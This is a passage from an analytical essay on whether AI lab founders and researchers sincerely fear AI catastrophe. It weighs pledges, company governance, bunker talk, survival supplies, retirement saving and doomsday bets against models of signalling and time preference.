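Amodei's essay covers many of AI's dangers, but he justified the pledge by arguing that people who get rich from AI have a responsibility to address its economic consequences. The only publicly known gift fits that reason better than it fits a fear of extinction. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said at least one co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. Such a gift might also improve relations with an administration that had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

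Several of the founders were interested in charity long before they had a company. Kaplan recalls that he and Amodei, then both doctoral students, spent a car journey discussing how to find the charities that do the most good. In 2010 Amodei pledged a tenth of his income, becoming the 43rd member of Giving What We Can, which runs the pledge. According to Infobae (2026), he has explained publicly how he directed $10,000 to VillageReach, which works to improve access to vaccines. Two other founders, Tom Brown and Jack Clark, have made the same pledge.

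This record makes it more likely that those three will keep the larger pledge. It also makes the pledge weaker evidence that they fear AI, because an existing inclination to give away much of what they earned could explain why they would give away a fortune. A signature proves little on its own, though. Sam Bankman-Fried, who later went to prison for fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, made the same 10 per cent promise.

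Where the founders give their money, and how quickly, would reveal more about what they fear. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone within ten years should want to fund research on preventing this soon, because a donation in the 2040s might come too late. The $280 million that each founder has already raised would pay for a great deal of that research. If they spend most of it on poverty or vaccines, they will be acting generously but giving little evidence that they fear AI.

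### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, voted with other board members to remove Altman in November 2023. He later testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, according to Business Standard's *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*. Hundreds of employees threatened to quit, and within days Sutskever called for Altman's return because he thought the company would otherwise collapse. He lost his board seat and left OpenAI in May 2024.

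The following month he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) describes its sole stated purpose as building a superintelligence, an AI more capable than people, that is safe and serves human interests. The company said it would not release a product until it had built this superintelligence, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*.

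Investors valued SSI at $5 billion in September 2024, three months after it began, and at $32 billion the following April. The $32 billion figure was still the latest public valuation when the chipmaker Nvidia took a further stake in July 2026. The size of the stake was undisclosed, but The Information put it at several billion dollars, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. SSI expects the deal to increase its computing power tenfold within a year, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). By August, SSI had raised $7 billion in total, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

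Sutskever's prospects in 2024 were much better than the Amodeis' had been in 2021. By then investors had seen how valuable ChatGPT was and were eager to back a famous researcher, even one without a product. The Insider places SSI in a wave of new labs whose founders think OpenAI and Anthropic have overlooked promising research. People can start a lab for that reason without fearing AI.

He also kept his shares in OpenAI. On 11 May 2026 he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a profit-seeking business. Reuters (carried by Business Standard) and Observer both reported that he put his stake at about $7 billion, up from about $5 billion the previous November. OpenAI was worth far less when he left, but even a tenth of that value would have been $700 million, so he would still have been extremely rich if SSI had failed within a year.

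Sutskever's stake in OpenAI, like Coxon's shares in the company, is little evidence of insincerity, and it gives him a reason not to exaggerate the danger. But he also profits from it if OpenAI wins the race, even though he thought its chief executive was dishonest.

Sutskever gave better evidence of his sincerity in 2015, when he turned down a $6 million salary at Google to join OpenAI. OpenAI was then a new nonprofit, and nobody could have expected it to make him a billionaire. He must have wanted something other than money, though it could as easily have been scientific glory as safety.

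### Would someone afraid of AI build it?

The obvious objection to both companies is that people who believed AI could kill everyone would not build it. Anthropic's founders reply that others will build it anyway, so it is better to have careful people at the frontier, where they can show that safety and commercial success are compatible. According to Financial Express, Amodei told *TIME* he hoped Anthropic's presence in the industry would make other labs "more like us". The company calls this a "race to the top".

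The reply works if its assumptions are right. Suppose a founder thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if the existing labs continue without her. If she expects her example to make them more careful and cut the risk to 17 per cent, she has a good reason to build AI, and that reason gets stronger the more she cares about the danger. If she expects another competitor to make everyone hurry and raise the risk to 23 per cent, the same fear is a reason to stay out. Her decision to build therefore shows which effect she expects, or says she expects, but it shows very little about how frightened she is.

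Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, says many researchers he knows think that Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". They presumably share its founders' view of the danger but not their belief that the company reduces it.

Critics answer that the argument is suspiciously convenient, because people who would like to run a powerful AI company can use it to conclude that they should. It also helps sell shares. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns of catastrophe while suggesting that it is best placed to deal with the danger, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) points out. Kokotajlo compared such reasoning to a debt that never comes due, because it gives a founder no reason to stop as long as less careful rivals remain.

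According to thezvi, the prospectus shows that Anthropic will not slow development on its own. In his reading, recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people, including Jacob Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

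Self-interest may well have distorted the founders' judgement, but that would make them biased rather than insincere, since people easily come to believe arguments they profit from. Their belief that humanity is safer because Anthropic exists is the most open to this suspicion. Their belief that AI is dangerous is less suspect, because someone with a large stake in an AI company would be more comfortable thinking its product was harmless. The marketing objection identifies a reason for them to say that AI is dangerous, but they could say so without believing it.

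The argument that the frontier needs careful builders was also a weaker reason to found SSI than it had been to found Anthropic. By 2024 Anthropic already presented itself as the careful lab, so a person who mainly wanted such a lab at the frontier did not need to start another one. Leike joined Anthropic the same month that Sutskever left OpenAI. Earlier, the OpenAI directors who removed Altman had discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever testified that he was "not excited" about merging with another company. He may have doubted Anthropic's methods, and he told associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb".

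### Promises an ambitious founder would avoid

Some founding choices would distinguish a founder who believes the warnings from an ambitious sceptic, because they take away what the sceptic wants. A founder could limit the profit anyone can make, hand control to outsiders, or make a binding promise to stop if the work becomes too dangerous. Anthropic has done part of this.

The company is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance investors' interests against a wider good. That has not limited how rich its founders can become. In October 2026 the company announced a charitable fund and put 5 per cent of its shares into it. The founders own about a tenth of the company, so they bore about $7 billion of the cost at the listing price. Unlike the personal pledges, this transfer has taken place. But the company wholly owns the fund and has not announced when the fund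 will pay anything out.

Outsiders have some control through the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, can appoint a majority of Anthropic's board. But the founders control general shareholder votes, and thezvi notes that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust. He considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Ordinary shareholders must have faith that the founders will do the right thing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

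These arrangements protect the founders from investors but do much less to constrain the founders themselves. A sincere founder needs that protection, because investors might otherwise force the company to accept dangerous but profitable work. It may have helped Anthropic refuse the Pentagon's terms. But an ambitious founder who did not fear AI would want it just as much. The Trust would be stronger evidence of sincerity if it could stop the founders from training a model and they could not overrule it.

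Anthropic's safety policy once committed the company to halt development if its models outpaced its ability to control them. In February 2026 the company replaced that commitment with nonbinding roadmaps. The change does not show that the founders were insincere, because a sincere founder might have made it for fear that less careful companies would take the lead if Anthropic paused alone. But the original commitment is now weak evidence that they were sincere, because an insincere founder risks almost nothing by making a promise he can withdraw when keeping it would hurt the company.

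SSI made a different kind of promise, to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligence. This removed one commercial reason to hurry, and by July 2026 the company had released no product and given no public demonstration. The promise has cost Sutskever less than it would cost most founders, because investors have given him billions of dollars without asking for revenue. It may be about to end, since Globes reported in August that SSI might soon unveil a language model. The lab is secretive, so outsiders would find it hard to judge whether it has been unusually careful. It discourages staff from mentioning the company on LinkedIn and makes job candidates lock their phones in a signal-proof cage before they enter the office.

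## Private precautions and bets on catastrophe

Resignations, pledges and company launches are public, so they can bring fame. A researcher who quietly spent a tenth of her savings preparing for an AI disaster would gain none, so her spending could be better evidence of belief than a larger public sacrifice.

Private precautions are hard for outsiders to verify. If a colleague reports one secondhand, outsiders depend on his memory and honesty. If the researcher describes it herself, she is now speaking to an audience, and they have only her word that she took it. Bank statements or land records would be more reliable, but people seldom publish them.

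### A bunker for OpenAI's scientists

In the summer of 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was explaining a plan to new researchers when he said, "Once we all get into the bunker". One of them interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. Sutskever replied, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," and added that nobody would have to go in. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

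The journalist Karen Hao tells this story in her book *Empire of AI*, and Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* reproduces the passage from an extract in *The Atlantic*. Her source for the conversation is one researcher who was in the room. Two other people told her that Sutskever commonly mentioned such a bunker, which supports the claim that he talked this way but doesn't confirm his exact words. Hetzner and Ivanova's *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (2025) attributes part of the exchange to "people present", which makes it sound better supported than it is in Hao's text. Neither OpenAI nor Sutskever answered their request for comment, which they sent outside normal hours.

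Three sources are reasonable evidence that Sutskever talked about a bunker, but nobody has reported that OpenAI built one, chose a site or set aside any money. The talk cost him nothing, and even if OpenAI had gone ahead, the company would presumably have paid for it.

His stated reason was that governments around the world would want such a powerful technology, so the scientists who built it would need protection. A bunker might protect them from kidnappers or a foreign attack, but it would be of little use against a superintelligent machine trying to kill everyone. The remark is evidence that Sutskever thought AGI would be extraordinarily powerful, and it fits Hao's report that he thought it was imminent. But someone could believe both and still expect to keep the machine under control.

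He may have feared extinction as well. By then he was spending half his time on AI safety, and people around him found him both more excited and more afraid than before. The researcher who described the meeting told Hao that Sutskever was one of a group who believe AGI "will bring about a rapture". In some Christian teaching, God takes believers up to heaven in the rapture, so the word suggests salvation at least as much as destruction.

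A marketing motive is unlikely, because Sutskever was not speaking to reporters or investors and the remark took almost two years to reach the public. But he was speaking to recruits, and it is flattering to hear that governments will fight over your work. If he didn't believe this, he might have said it once to impress new staff, but he would have had less reason to keep bringing it up with colleagues who had already heard it. The strict secrecy at Safe Superintelligence, the company he founded next, fits the same worry about outsiders who want the technology.

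### Supplies for any disaster

Sam Altman, unlike Sutskever, described land and supplies he said he already had. In 2016, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and had recently co-founded OpenAI, he told a group of company founders that he prepared for survival. He said he tried not to think about it too much, but had weapons, gold, medicines, other supplies and "a big patch of land in Big Sur I can fly to". He was speaking at a Y Combinator party, according to Futurism, while a writer for the *New Yorker* was profiling him.

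SFist (2016) quotes three dangers he named in the profile. One was a lethal virus made in a laboratory, a possibility he took more seriously after Dutch researchers made bird flu much more contagious. The others were AI "that attacks us" and nuclear war over scarce resources. His backup plan for a pandemic was to fly with the investor Peter Thiel to Thiel's house in New Zealand.

The next table compares the supplies with the dangers they would help against.

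| What Altman said he had | Main use in a disaster | Ordinary reason to own it |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium iodide | Protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine | Living near a nuclear plant |
| Antibiotics | Treat bacterial infections, but not viruses | Travelling far from a doctor |
| Gas masks | Protect against some chemical and airborne threats | Few |
| Guns | Defence if public order breaks down | Hunting, sport or self-defence |
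| Gold | Keeps value if banks or currencies fail | Investment |
| Water and batteries | Any long interruption of supplies | Earthquakes and power cuts |
| Land in Big Sur | Somewhere to go outside the city | Holidays or investment |

Several of these precautions would help in a nuclear war or a pandemic. Some would also be useful in an AI attack that used a virus or nuclear weapons, but a person who had never heard of AI risk could have drawn up the same list.

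The supplies were also cheap for Altman. By 2016 he owned five cars, two of them McLarens, according to Fortune (2023). The masks, medicines, water and batteries probably cost less than any of the cars, and he could resell the gold and land. He would have had reason to buy all this even if he thought a disaster very unlikely.

People can also prepare in this way without fearing AI. Altman told the *New Yorker* that his problem was that when his friends got drunk, they talked about how the world might end. Having an escape plan may have been partly a shared hobby among rich people in Silicon Valley. Altman also described his supplies to founders at a party with a journalist present, so they don't count as a hidden precaution.

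The date of Altman's remarks is more informative than his supplies. When he listed an AI attack among his fears in 2016, OpenAI was a small nonprofit with no product to sell. This is some evidence that he had the fear before he had a commercial reason to voice it, but it doesn't show what he believes now or how he ranked AI against viruses and bombs.

The Cognitive Revolution's *Blueprint for AI Armageddon* says that Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, decided to buy a bio shelter, a refuge from airborne disease, for his family. Clymer worked at Redwood Research, a research organisation outside the big labs, so his decision is not evidence about lab insiders. He discussed it on a podcast about a story he had written in which AI takes over within two years. The shelter would be useful in an engineered pandemic, whether an AI or a human terrorist started it. Fewer people own a bio shelter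 than own gold or bottled water, so owning one is a better sign of an unusual fear than owning most of the items on Altman's list.

### Savings in three banks

Geoffrey Hinton described a much smaller step in an interview that CBS (2025) broadcast that April, two years after he left Google. He had spread his savings across three banks because he expected AI to become very good at designing cyberattacks. He no longer considered Canadian banks safe, though he regarded them as better regulated than American ones. He said he wouldn't be surprised if an attack brought one down within ten years. If his bank held his shares and attackers sold them, he reasoned, his money would be gone.

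My Money Blog reproduces part of the transcript, in which Hinton calls this "the first practical thing I've done". When the interviewer asked whether there was anything else like it, he replied that this was the main thing.

Splitting savings this way doesn't lower the average loss. Suppose each bank has a 3 per cent chance of a ruinous attack over ten years, and the attacks are independent.

| | All savings in one bank | Savings split across three banks |
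|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing something | 3% | 8.7% |
| Chance of losing everything | 3% | About 1 in 37,000 |
| Average loss | 3% of savings | 3% of savings |

With three banks, Hinton is more likely to lose something but very unlikely to lose everything. He also had a reason to think the average loss would fall. If an attack destroyed one Canadian bank, he said, the others would get "a lot more serious" about security, so a second attack would be less likely to succeed.

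Dividing money between banks requires a few forms and some extra bookkeeping, so it makes sense for a cautious saver who thinks an attack is a remote possibility. Hinton's decision to do it therefore gives almost no idea of how likely he thought an attack was. My Money Blog, whose writer was trying and failing to keep up with AI, recommended the same precaution to ordinary readers, and TechRadar's *The Godfather of AI is more worried than ever* also called it good advice. Many wealthy people already divide their money this way because deposit insurance covers only a limited sum at each bank.

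Still, Hinton's story is believable. Someone inventing a precaution to impress viewers would probably have chosen something less dull than opening bank accounts. The step also matches the danger he gave as his reason, AI-assisted theft. It shows that he took that danger seriously enough to open new accounts, but not that he believes AI might kill people, since having three accounts instead of one would not protect him from that.

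Altman's supplies have the same limitation, because they help only if he survives the disaster. An individual can do little to prepare for human extinction. Someone who expects it is more likely to change their savings and retirement plans.

### Retirement and family

Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI, writing on X that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development. When he thought about where to raise a future family or how much to save for retirement, he wondered, "Will humanity even make it to that point?" (Fortune, 2025).

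Adler's sentence about retirement is weak evidence that his fear had affected his private decisions. He described a doubt, but did not say that he had stopped saving, moved house or decided against having children. A person who was saving as much as ever could have written the same sentence. Writing the post may have carried some risk to his career, but the sentence about retirement did not add to that risk.

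Nate Soares told *The Atlantic* that he no longer saves for retirement, explaining, "I just don't expect the world to be around", as Tangermann reports in *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*. Dan Hendrycks told the magazine that he did not expect humanity to survive until he retired. But both are campaigners outside the labs. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for many years, and Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. A headline about "AI experts" could easily lead a reader to think that the people building the systems have stopped saving for retirement.

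In theory, not saving is an unusually good signal of belief in catastrophe. In Spence's model, schooling signals ability because it costs able workers less than others, and not saving likewise costs believers less than pretenders. A man who is sure that the world will end before he is 65 loses nothing by spending his pension contributions on holidays. Someone who only pretends to believe this would expect to be poor at 70 if he did the same. However, he can avoid that loss by telling a reporter that he has stopped saving while he keeps paying into his pension.

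Even a real, empty pension account could have other explanations. Many young adults save nothing for retirement because they spend the money on rent or because old age seems far off. A lab employee with $5 million in shares doesn't need a pension. Someone who expects AI to make everybody rich has almost as good a reason to stop saving as someone who expects it to kill everybody.

Decisions about children are even harder to interpret. Giving up the hope of a family could be the biggest sacrifice anyone makes out of fear of AI, and people usually make it in private. But people decide against having children for many reasons, often several at once. Having children isn't evidence of insincerity either. If the risk of extinction were 10 per cent in each decade, a child born today would have an 81 per cent chance of avoiding it until age 20, and many frightened parents would think that good enough.

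### Paying the followers of a prophecy

A choice between earlier and later payments can test a belief in doomsday more directly. Someone who is sure the world will end on a certain date should prefer even a small sum before that date to a large one after it, because the later money would be useless to them. A person who only claims to believe this has to give up the large sum to keep up the claim.

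Harold Camping, who ran the Christian broadcaster Family Radio from Oakland, California, predicted that the Rapture would happen on 21 May 2011. Shortly before that date, four economists offered some of his followers a choice between $5 immediately and a larger amount, up to $500, payable four weeks later, after the predicted date (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2016, *The economics of faith*). They made the same offers to Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return soon but did not accept Camping's date. The two groups together included only a few dozen people.

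The great majority of Camping's followers took the $5, even when the alternative was $500. The Adventists were mostly willing to wait for much smaller increases. A person might take $5 today out of impatience, or because they doubt that a stranger will come back with the money, but the Adventists had the same reasons to take it.

The gap between the two sums is a rough measure of conviction. If someone chooses $5 now over $500 later, and neither impatience nor distrust affects the choice, they must think they have less than a 1 per cent chance of being around to spend the $500. Few people who resign from an AI lab reveal their beliefs this precisely.

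Augenblick and colleagues also tested whether members would drop these beliefs if keeping them cost money. They treated faith as something a person can "demand", like a product, because it offers comfort or the hope of salvation. If so, a half-believer might keep his faith while it was free but give it up for $500. By varying the payment, they could look for such people, and they concluded that the members' beliefs were sincere and extreme and did not respond to the price.

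A follower might still have refused the $500 because accepting it felt like betraying God or fellow believers, in which case the choice would reflect loyalty as well as expectation. But if followers privately expected life to go on as usual, it would be surprising for nearly all of them to give up $495 out of loyalty.

The Rapture did not take place on 21 May. Camping moved his prediction for the end of the world to October, and was wrong again. His followers had passed a much better test of sincerity than any AI researcher has faced, but their belief was false. They had no special information about the date, whereas lab insiders do know things about AI that outsiders don't.

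### Betting on the end of the world

Nobody seems to have made a similar offer to AI lab staff, but a few people outside the labs have made bets on the same principle. A pessimist who wins an ordinary bet on extinction can't collect, so in these bets the optimist pays first, and the pessimist pays back a larger sum if humanity survives.

In January 2017 Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute where Soares works and one of the earliest people to warn that AI could kill everyone. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that nobody controls has ended the world by the start of 2030 (Caplan 2017). Caplan wins if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" then, or if a person has deliberately used an AI to end the world.

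Camping's followers were choosing between a sum now and one a hundred times larger four weeks later. Here the sum only doubles over 13 years, so ordinary interest explains much more of the choice. Caplan pointed out that money earning 5.5 per cent a year after inflation would double in the same time. He called it mainly a bet that interest rates would stay below that level.

The strength of belief needed to justify the bet depends on the interest rate. Let r be the rate after inflation, n the number of years and p the probability that the world ends within that time. Yudkowsky gets $100 now, and with probability 1 − p he pays $200 after n years, which is worth $200/(1 + r)ⁿ today. He comes out ahead on average if p is greater than 1 − (1 + r)ⁿ/2.

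The next table gives that threshold for several interest rates. The last column applies the same formula to a newer bet, which is assumed to run for three years and nine months. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, announced that he had paid $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date in 2030.

| Interest rate after inflation | Belief needed for the 2017 bet | Belief needed for the 2026 bet |
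|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | None | 39% |
| 20% | None | 1% |

At 4 per cent interest, Yudkowsky would gain on average if he thought AI had more than a 17 per cent chance of ending the world before 2030. At 2 per cent, the threshold is 35 per cent, so a modest disagreement about interest rates roughly doubles the minimum probability an observer can infer from his bet.

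In the comments under Caplan's post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since a mortgage wouldn't have to be repaid after the end of the world either. If Yudkowsky could borrow $100 from a bank at 4 per cent after inflation, he would owe $167 in 2030 if the world survived and nothing if it didn't. The bank loan is better than the bet if the world survives and just as good if it doesn't. A pessimist who cared only about the money would therefore go to the bank, however frightened he was. Accepting Caplan's offer suggests either that he can't borrow at a low rate or that he has some other motive.

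Yudkowsky gave another motive. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars, one on the AI system AlphaGo and one on the presidential election, while Caplan kept winning his. He joked that he would exploit this record by getting Caplan to bet on the survival of the world. He warned that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance", so it should not be read as his considered forecast. But he added that an observer might learn something from his having thought to ask for the world to last until 2030.

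The stakes were also trivial. Another commenter mocked people who prove their sincerity on the most important matters by betting sums that are tiny compared with their income. An extra $100 in 13 years is less than many people would pay to get their views in front of an economist's readers. The bet adds very little evidence of Yudkowsky's sincerity, which is already plain from his having spent most of his adult life on this subject.

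### Larger bets and narrower ones

Colbourn's bet looks like better evidence, because at ordinary interest rates it makes financial sense only for someone who puts the chance of the world ending before 2030 at around 40 per cent or more. He isn't a lab insider either. He supports PauseAI, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI, and in 2024 he agreed to a bigger bet with another sceptic, who sent €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation.

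But he has been open about his reasons. He said he made the 2024 bet to back his warnings with money and get other people to take the danger as seriously as he does, so attention was part of his aim. He also lacked a steady income and had trouble getting a bank loan, which partly answers Sumner's objection in his case. And he expected his investments in start-ups and cryptocurrency to more than double by the end of 2027 if humanity survived. Someone who expects that could invest the €10,000, repay €20,000 and keep the rest, so he would expect to gain from the bet even if he thought AI was harmless.

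Colbourn could have expected to do more good with the money in 2024 than in 2028, so his reasons are consistent, but they make his bet hard to interpret as a forecast.

A reader of Caplan's blog described an older and cleverer bet. He claimed to have paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, in return for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody builds a superintelligent AI that does not share human values and the world survives. Yudkowsky owes nothing if no such AI appears, so he could take the bet without thinking superintelligence is near. Leaving interest aside, his side makes sense for someone who thinks there is less than a 1 per cent chance that such an AI will be built and the world will survive, whether because he is sure it would be deadly or because he doubts anyone will build it.

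The closest thing to a bet on catastrophe by a lab insider is a bet that AI will be powerful. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, made it with Caplan, and it runs until the end of 2044. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* explains that Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world economy changes dramatically, whether through a boom or a collapse. One of the winning conditions is that world output at least quadruples. An optimist who expected AI to cure every disease could take the same side, and Karnofsky couldn't collect if humanity went extinct.

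### A 10 per cent chance with no date

Caplan says he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the few years left, and that people who took their own pessimism seriously obviously would. If he is right, nearly everyone who warns of extinction is insincere, or at least hasn't thought about what the warning implies.

Caplan's argument has some force against someone who is nearly certain that the end will come before 2030. Even that person would struggle to borrow much, because most lenders want monthly payments to start immediately, and he might prefer to spend his last years preventing the disaster. But the argument fails against someone like Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance of catastrophe at more than 10 per cent over ten years. Someone with that estimate and no specific date in mind would value later money almost as much as a sceptic would.

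A 10 per cent risk of catastrophe spread evenly over ten years is about a 1.05 per cent chance in any one year. The next table assumes that money earns 4 per cent a year after inflation and is worth nothing to anyone after a catastrophe. It shows the later payment that would be worth as much as $100 today to someone with no fear of AI, and to people who expect a 10 or 50 per cent risk of catastrophe in every decade.

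| Payment arrives after | No fear | 10% risk per decade | 50% risk per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | $100.30 | $100.38 | $100.84 |
| One year | $104 | $105.10 | $111.46 |
| Ten years | $148 | $164 | $296 |
| Thirty years | $324 | $445 | $2,595 |

If the economists had offered Hubinger $5 now or $500 in four weeks, he should have taken the $500. His fear would justify asking for less than half a cent extra to wait. A sceptic would also take the $500, so the experiment that worked so well on Camping's followers would not show whether Hubinger believes his own warnings.

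Over a year, a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe per decade strengthens the motive to take money early as much as a rise in the interest rate from 4 per cent to 5.1 per cent. People's willingness to wait varies by far more than that for ordinary reasons. Someone paying off a credit card at 20 per cent has a much stronger motive to take money early than someone who fears AI at this level, so an observer who knows only that a person prefers money now has more reason to suspect debt than fear of AI.

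The same holds for borrowing. To a person with this fear, a loan at 8 per cent is about as attractive as a loan at 6.9 per cent would be to anyone else, because there is a small chance each year that nobody will have to repay it. That might persuade him to buy a slightly bigger house, but not to borrow as much as he can and spend it, since he sees a 90 per cent chance that he will be alive and in debt. He should also turn down the terms that Colbourn accepted, because he puts the chance that the world ends before 2030 at roughly 4 per cent, and the bet is worth taking only if that chance is at least about 40 per cent.

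Retirement saving should fall by more, but not to zero. A 35-year-old might normally save 15 per cent of her income for retirement at 65. If a given percentage change in spending matters as much to her now as it will then, a 10 per cent risk per decade should reduce her saving to about 11 per cent of income, because she has a 73 per cent chance of living to use it. A 50 per cent risk per decade should reduce it to about 2 per cent. Stopping entirely, as Soares did, therefore fits a belief in a much higher risk than Hubinger's lower limit. A lab employee who warns of a 10 per cent risk and keeps paying into a pension is acting consistently with that warning.

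The ten-year row of the table suggests a test that might work on lab insiders with stronger fears. Offered $100 now or $200 in ten years, a sceptic should wait, and so should someone who puts the chance of catastrophe by then at 10 per cent, but someone who puts it at 50 per cent should take the $100. The sum would have to be large enough to matter, and the insider would have to trust the payer. Even then, an employee with millions of dollars in shares that she can't yet sell might take the money now because she wants to buy a house.

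## Rewards from status, career and shared ideology

Private precautions and bets are rare among lab insiders, and their best-known sacrifices were public. Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Coxon and Alex Turner all became better known by leaving, and people who shared their fears praised them for it. How much this weakens the evidence depends on whether they could foresee the praise and whether someone who didn't believe the warnings would have wanted it.

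### Three motives for a good deed

Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), modelled how people decide whether to make a personal sacrifice that mainly benefits others, such as giving blood. People may care about the cause, any payment, and what others will think of them. Observers see only the act and have to guess the mix of motives.

In a simplified version for a yes-or-no choice, a person acts if

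v + my + xg > C

v is the value the person places on the act itself, y is the payment, and m is how much they care about money. x is the act's visibility, g is what the resulting admiration is worth to them, and C is the cost. In the model of resignations, v corresponds to b, and the payment and admiration together make up R.

The size of g depends on how good observers think the person's motive was. They admire the person less if they suspect that he or she wanted money or applause.

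Suppose 400 people can each do a good deed by giving up something worth 5 to them. Half are altruists, who value the deed at 6, and the others value it at 2. Half of each group also enjoy admiration, which is worth 5 to them if observers are certain they are altruists and proportionally less if observers are less certain.

| Circumstances | Who acts | Altruists among those who act |
|---|---|---|
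| Secret and unpaid | 200 altruists | 100% |
| Public and unpaid | 200 altruists and 100 others who enjoy admiration | 67% |
| Public, with a payment worth 4 | All 400 | 50% |

In the second row, observers think there is a two-thirds chance that anyone who acts is an altruist, so admiration is worth about 3.3 to those who enjoy it. Together with the 2 they get from the deed itself, this just makes up for what they give up by acting. In the third row, everyone acts, so observers learn nothing about who is an altruist.

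Paying people for good deeds can reduce the number they do, because some people do them to be admired and payment makes the deeds less admirable. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment in which schoolchildren collected less for charity when they were paid by results. They also note that typically fewer than 1 per cent of donations are anonymous, although anonymous donations are widely considered the most admirable.

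People may also want to think well of themselves, a motive the same model covers. Like a clear conscience, self-respect is a reward mainly for people who believe their own warnings, so this motive does little to weaken the evidence of sincerity.

### The audience for Coxon's post

Coxon's resignation post had over 115 million views by the next day (Mills) and 169 million by 13 September (paddo, *I Agree With Jacob*, 2026). Coxon then gave interviews to Wired, Axios and CBS News (The Free Press Journal, *Meet Jacob Coxon*, 2026), and he also appeared on CNN and Fox News.

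A reward could have motivated Coxon only if he expected it, and he had little reason to expect an audience of this size. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jan Leike's resignation post in 2024 drew 6.1 million views and Mrinank Sharma's in February 2026 drew about a million. Leike and Sharma were more senior than Coxon, whose X account had almost no previous activity. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal and AFP that the response surprised him. He might have said so even if he had expected it, but the view counts for the earlier posts support his claim.

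Much of the attention Coxon received was due to events outside his control. paddo credits his former colleagues, several of whom publicly backed him within days. Amrith Ramkumar, who interviewed Coxon for the Journal, made a similar point in a television interview carried by TPT, saying that the colleagues could have distanced themselves from him. Lichtenberg thinks timing mattered more. The public had turned against the AI industry's data centres that year, and 64 per cent of people in one poll thought building them rapidly was not a good thing.

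Lichtenberg also describes an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. True and false warnings can both spread this way, so 169 million views are no evidence that Coxon was right.

Coxon did prepare for some publicity. The Journal posted its exclusive 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three advocates of AI regulation, including Kokotajlo, shared the thread within 15 minutes. Coxon said he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community, according to the Journal's later profile of him, republished by Hindustan Times as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

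He could count on a day or two of news coverage. If he hoped for an audience like Leike's, he got about 28 times the attention he hoped for. Attention on Leike's scale might still tempt someone who wanted fame badly, but only if they valued it more than the shares and salary they were giving up.

A more damaging claim is that a communications firm with clients in AI safety helped arrange Coxon's media appearances. Fox News presenter Bret Baier asked him whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward, and he answered, "Not at all." Pirate Wires later reported the firm's involvement, citing two unnamed people and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. Neither Coxon nor the firm immediately responded.

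The email is consistent with the firm stepping in only after the post spread. He may also have thought Baier was asking about his decision to resign. Otherwise his answer was misleading, since by his own account he had at least taken advice. That would be a reason to trust his account of his motives less. But it would be weak evidence about whether he fears AI, because a person who thought everyone might die would want help reaching as many people as possible.

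Anyone who resigns after Coxon knows from his fame that an unknown researcher can become a household name overnight. Even if few could repeat it, the chance of fame is an added reward, so an identical resignation in 2027 would be weaker evidence of sincerity.

### The price of being known

The attention Jacob Coxon received was often unpleasant. Gizmodo ran the headline *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, and The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria* (2026) dismissed him as "this random guy" who was suddenly on every channel. Supporters of faster AI development accused him of taking part in a plot to get regulations that would favour the biggest companies.

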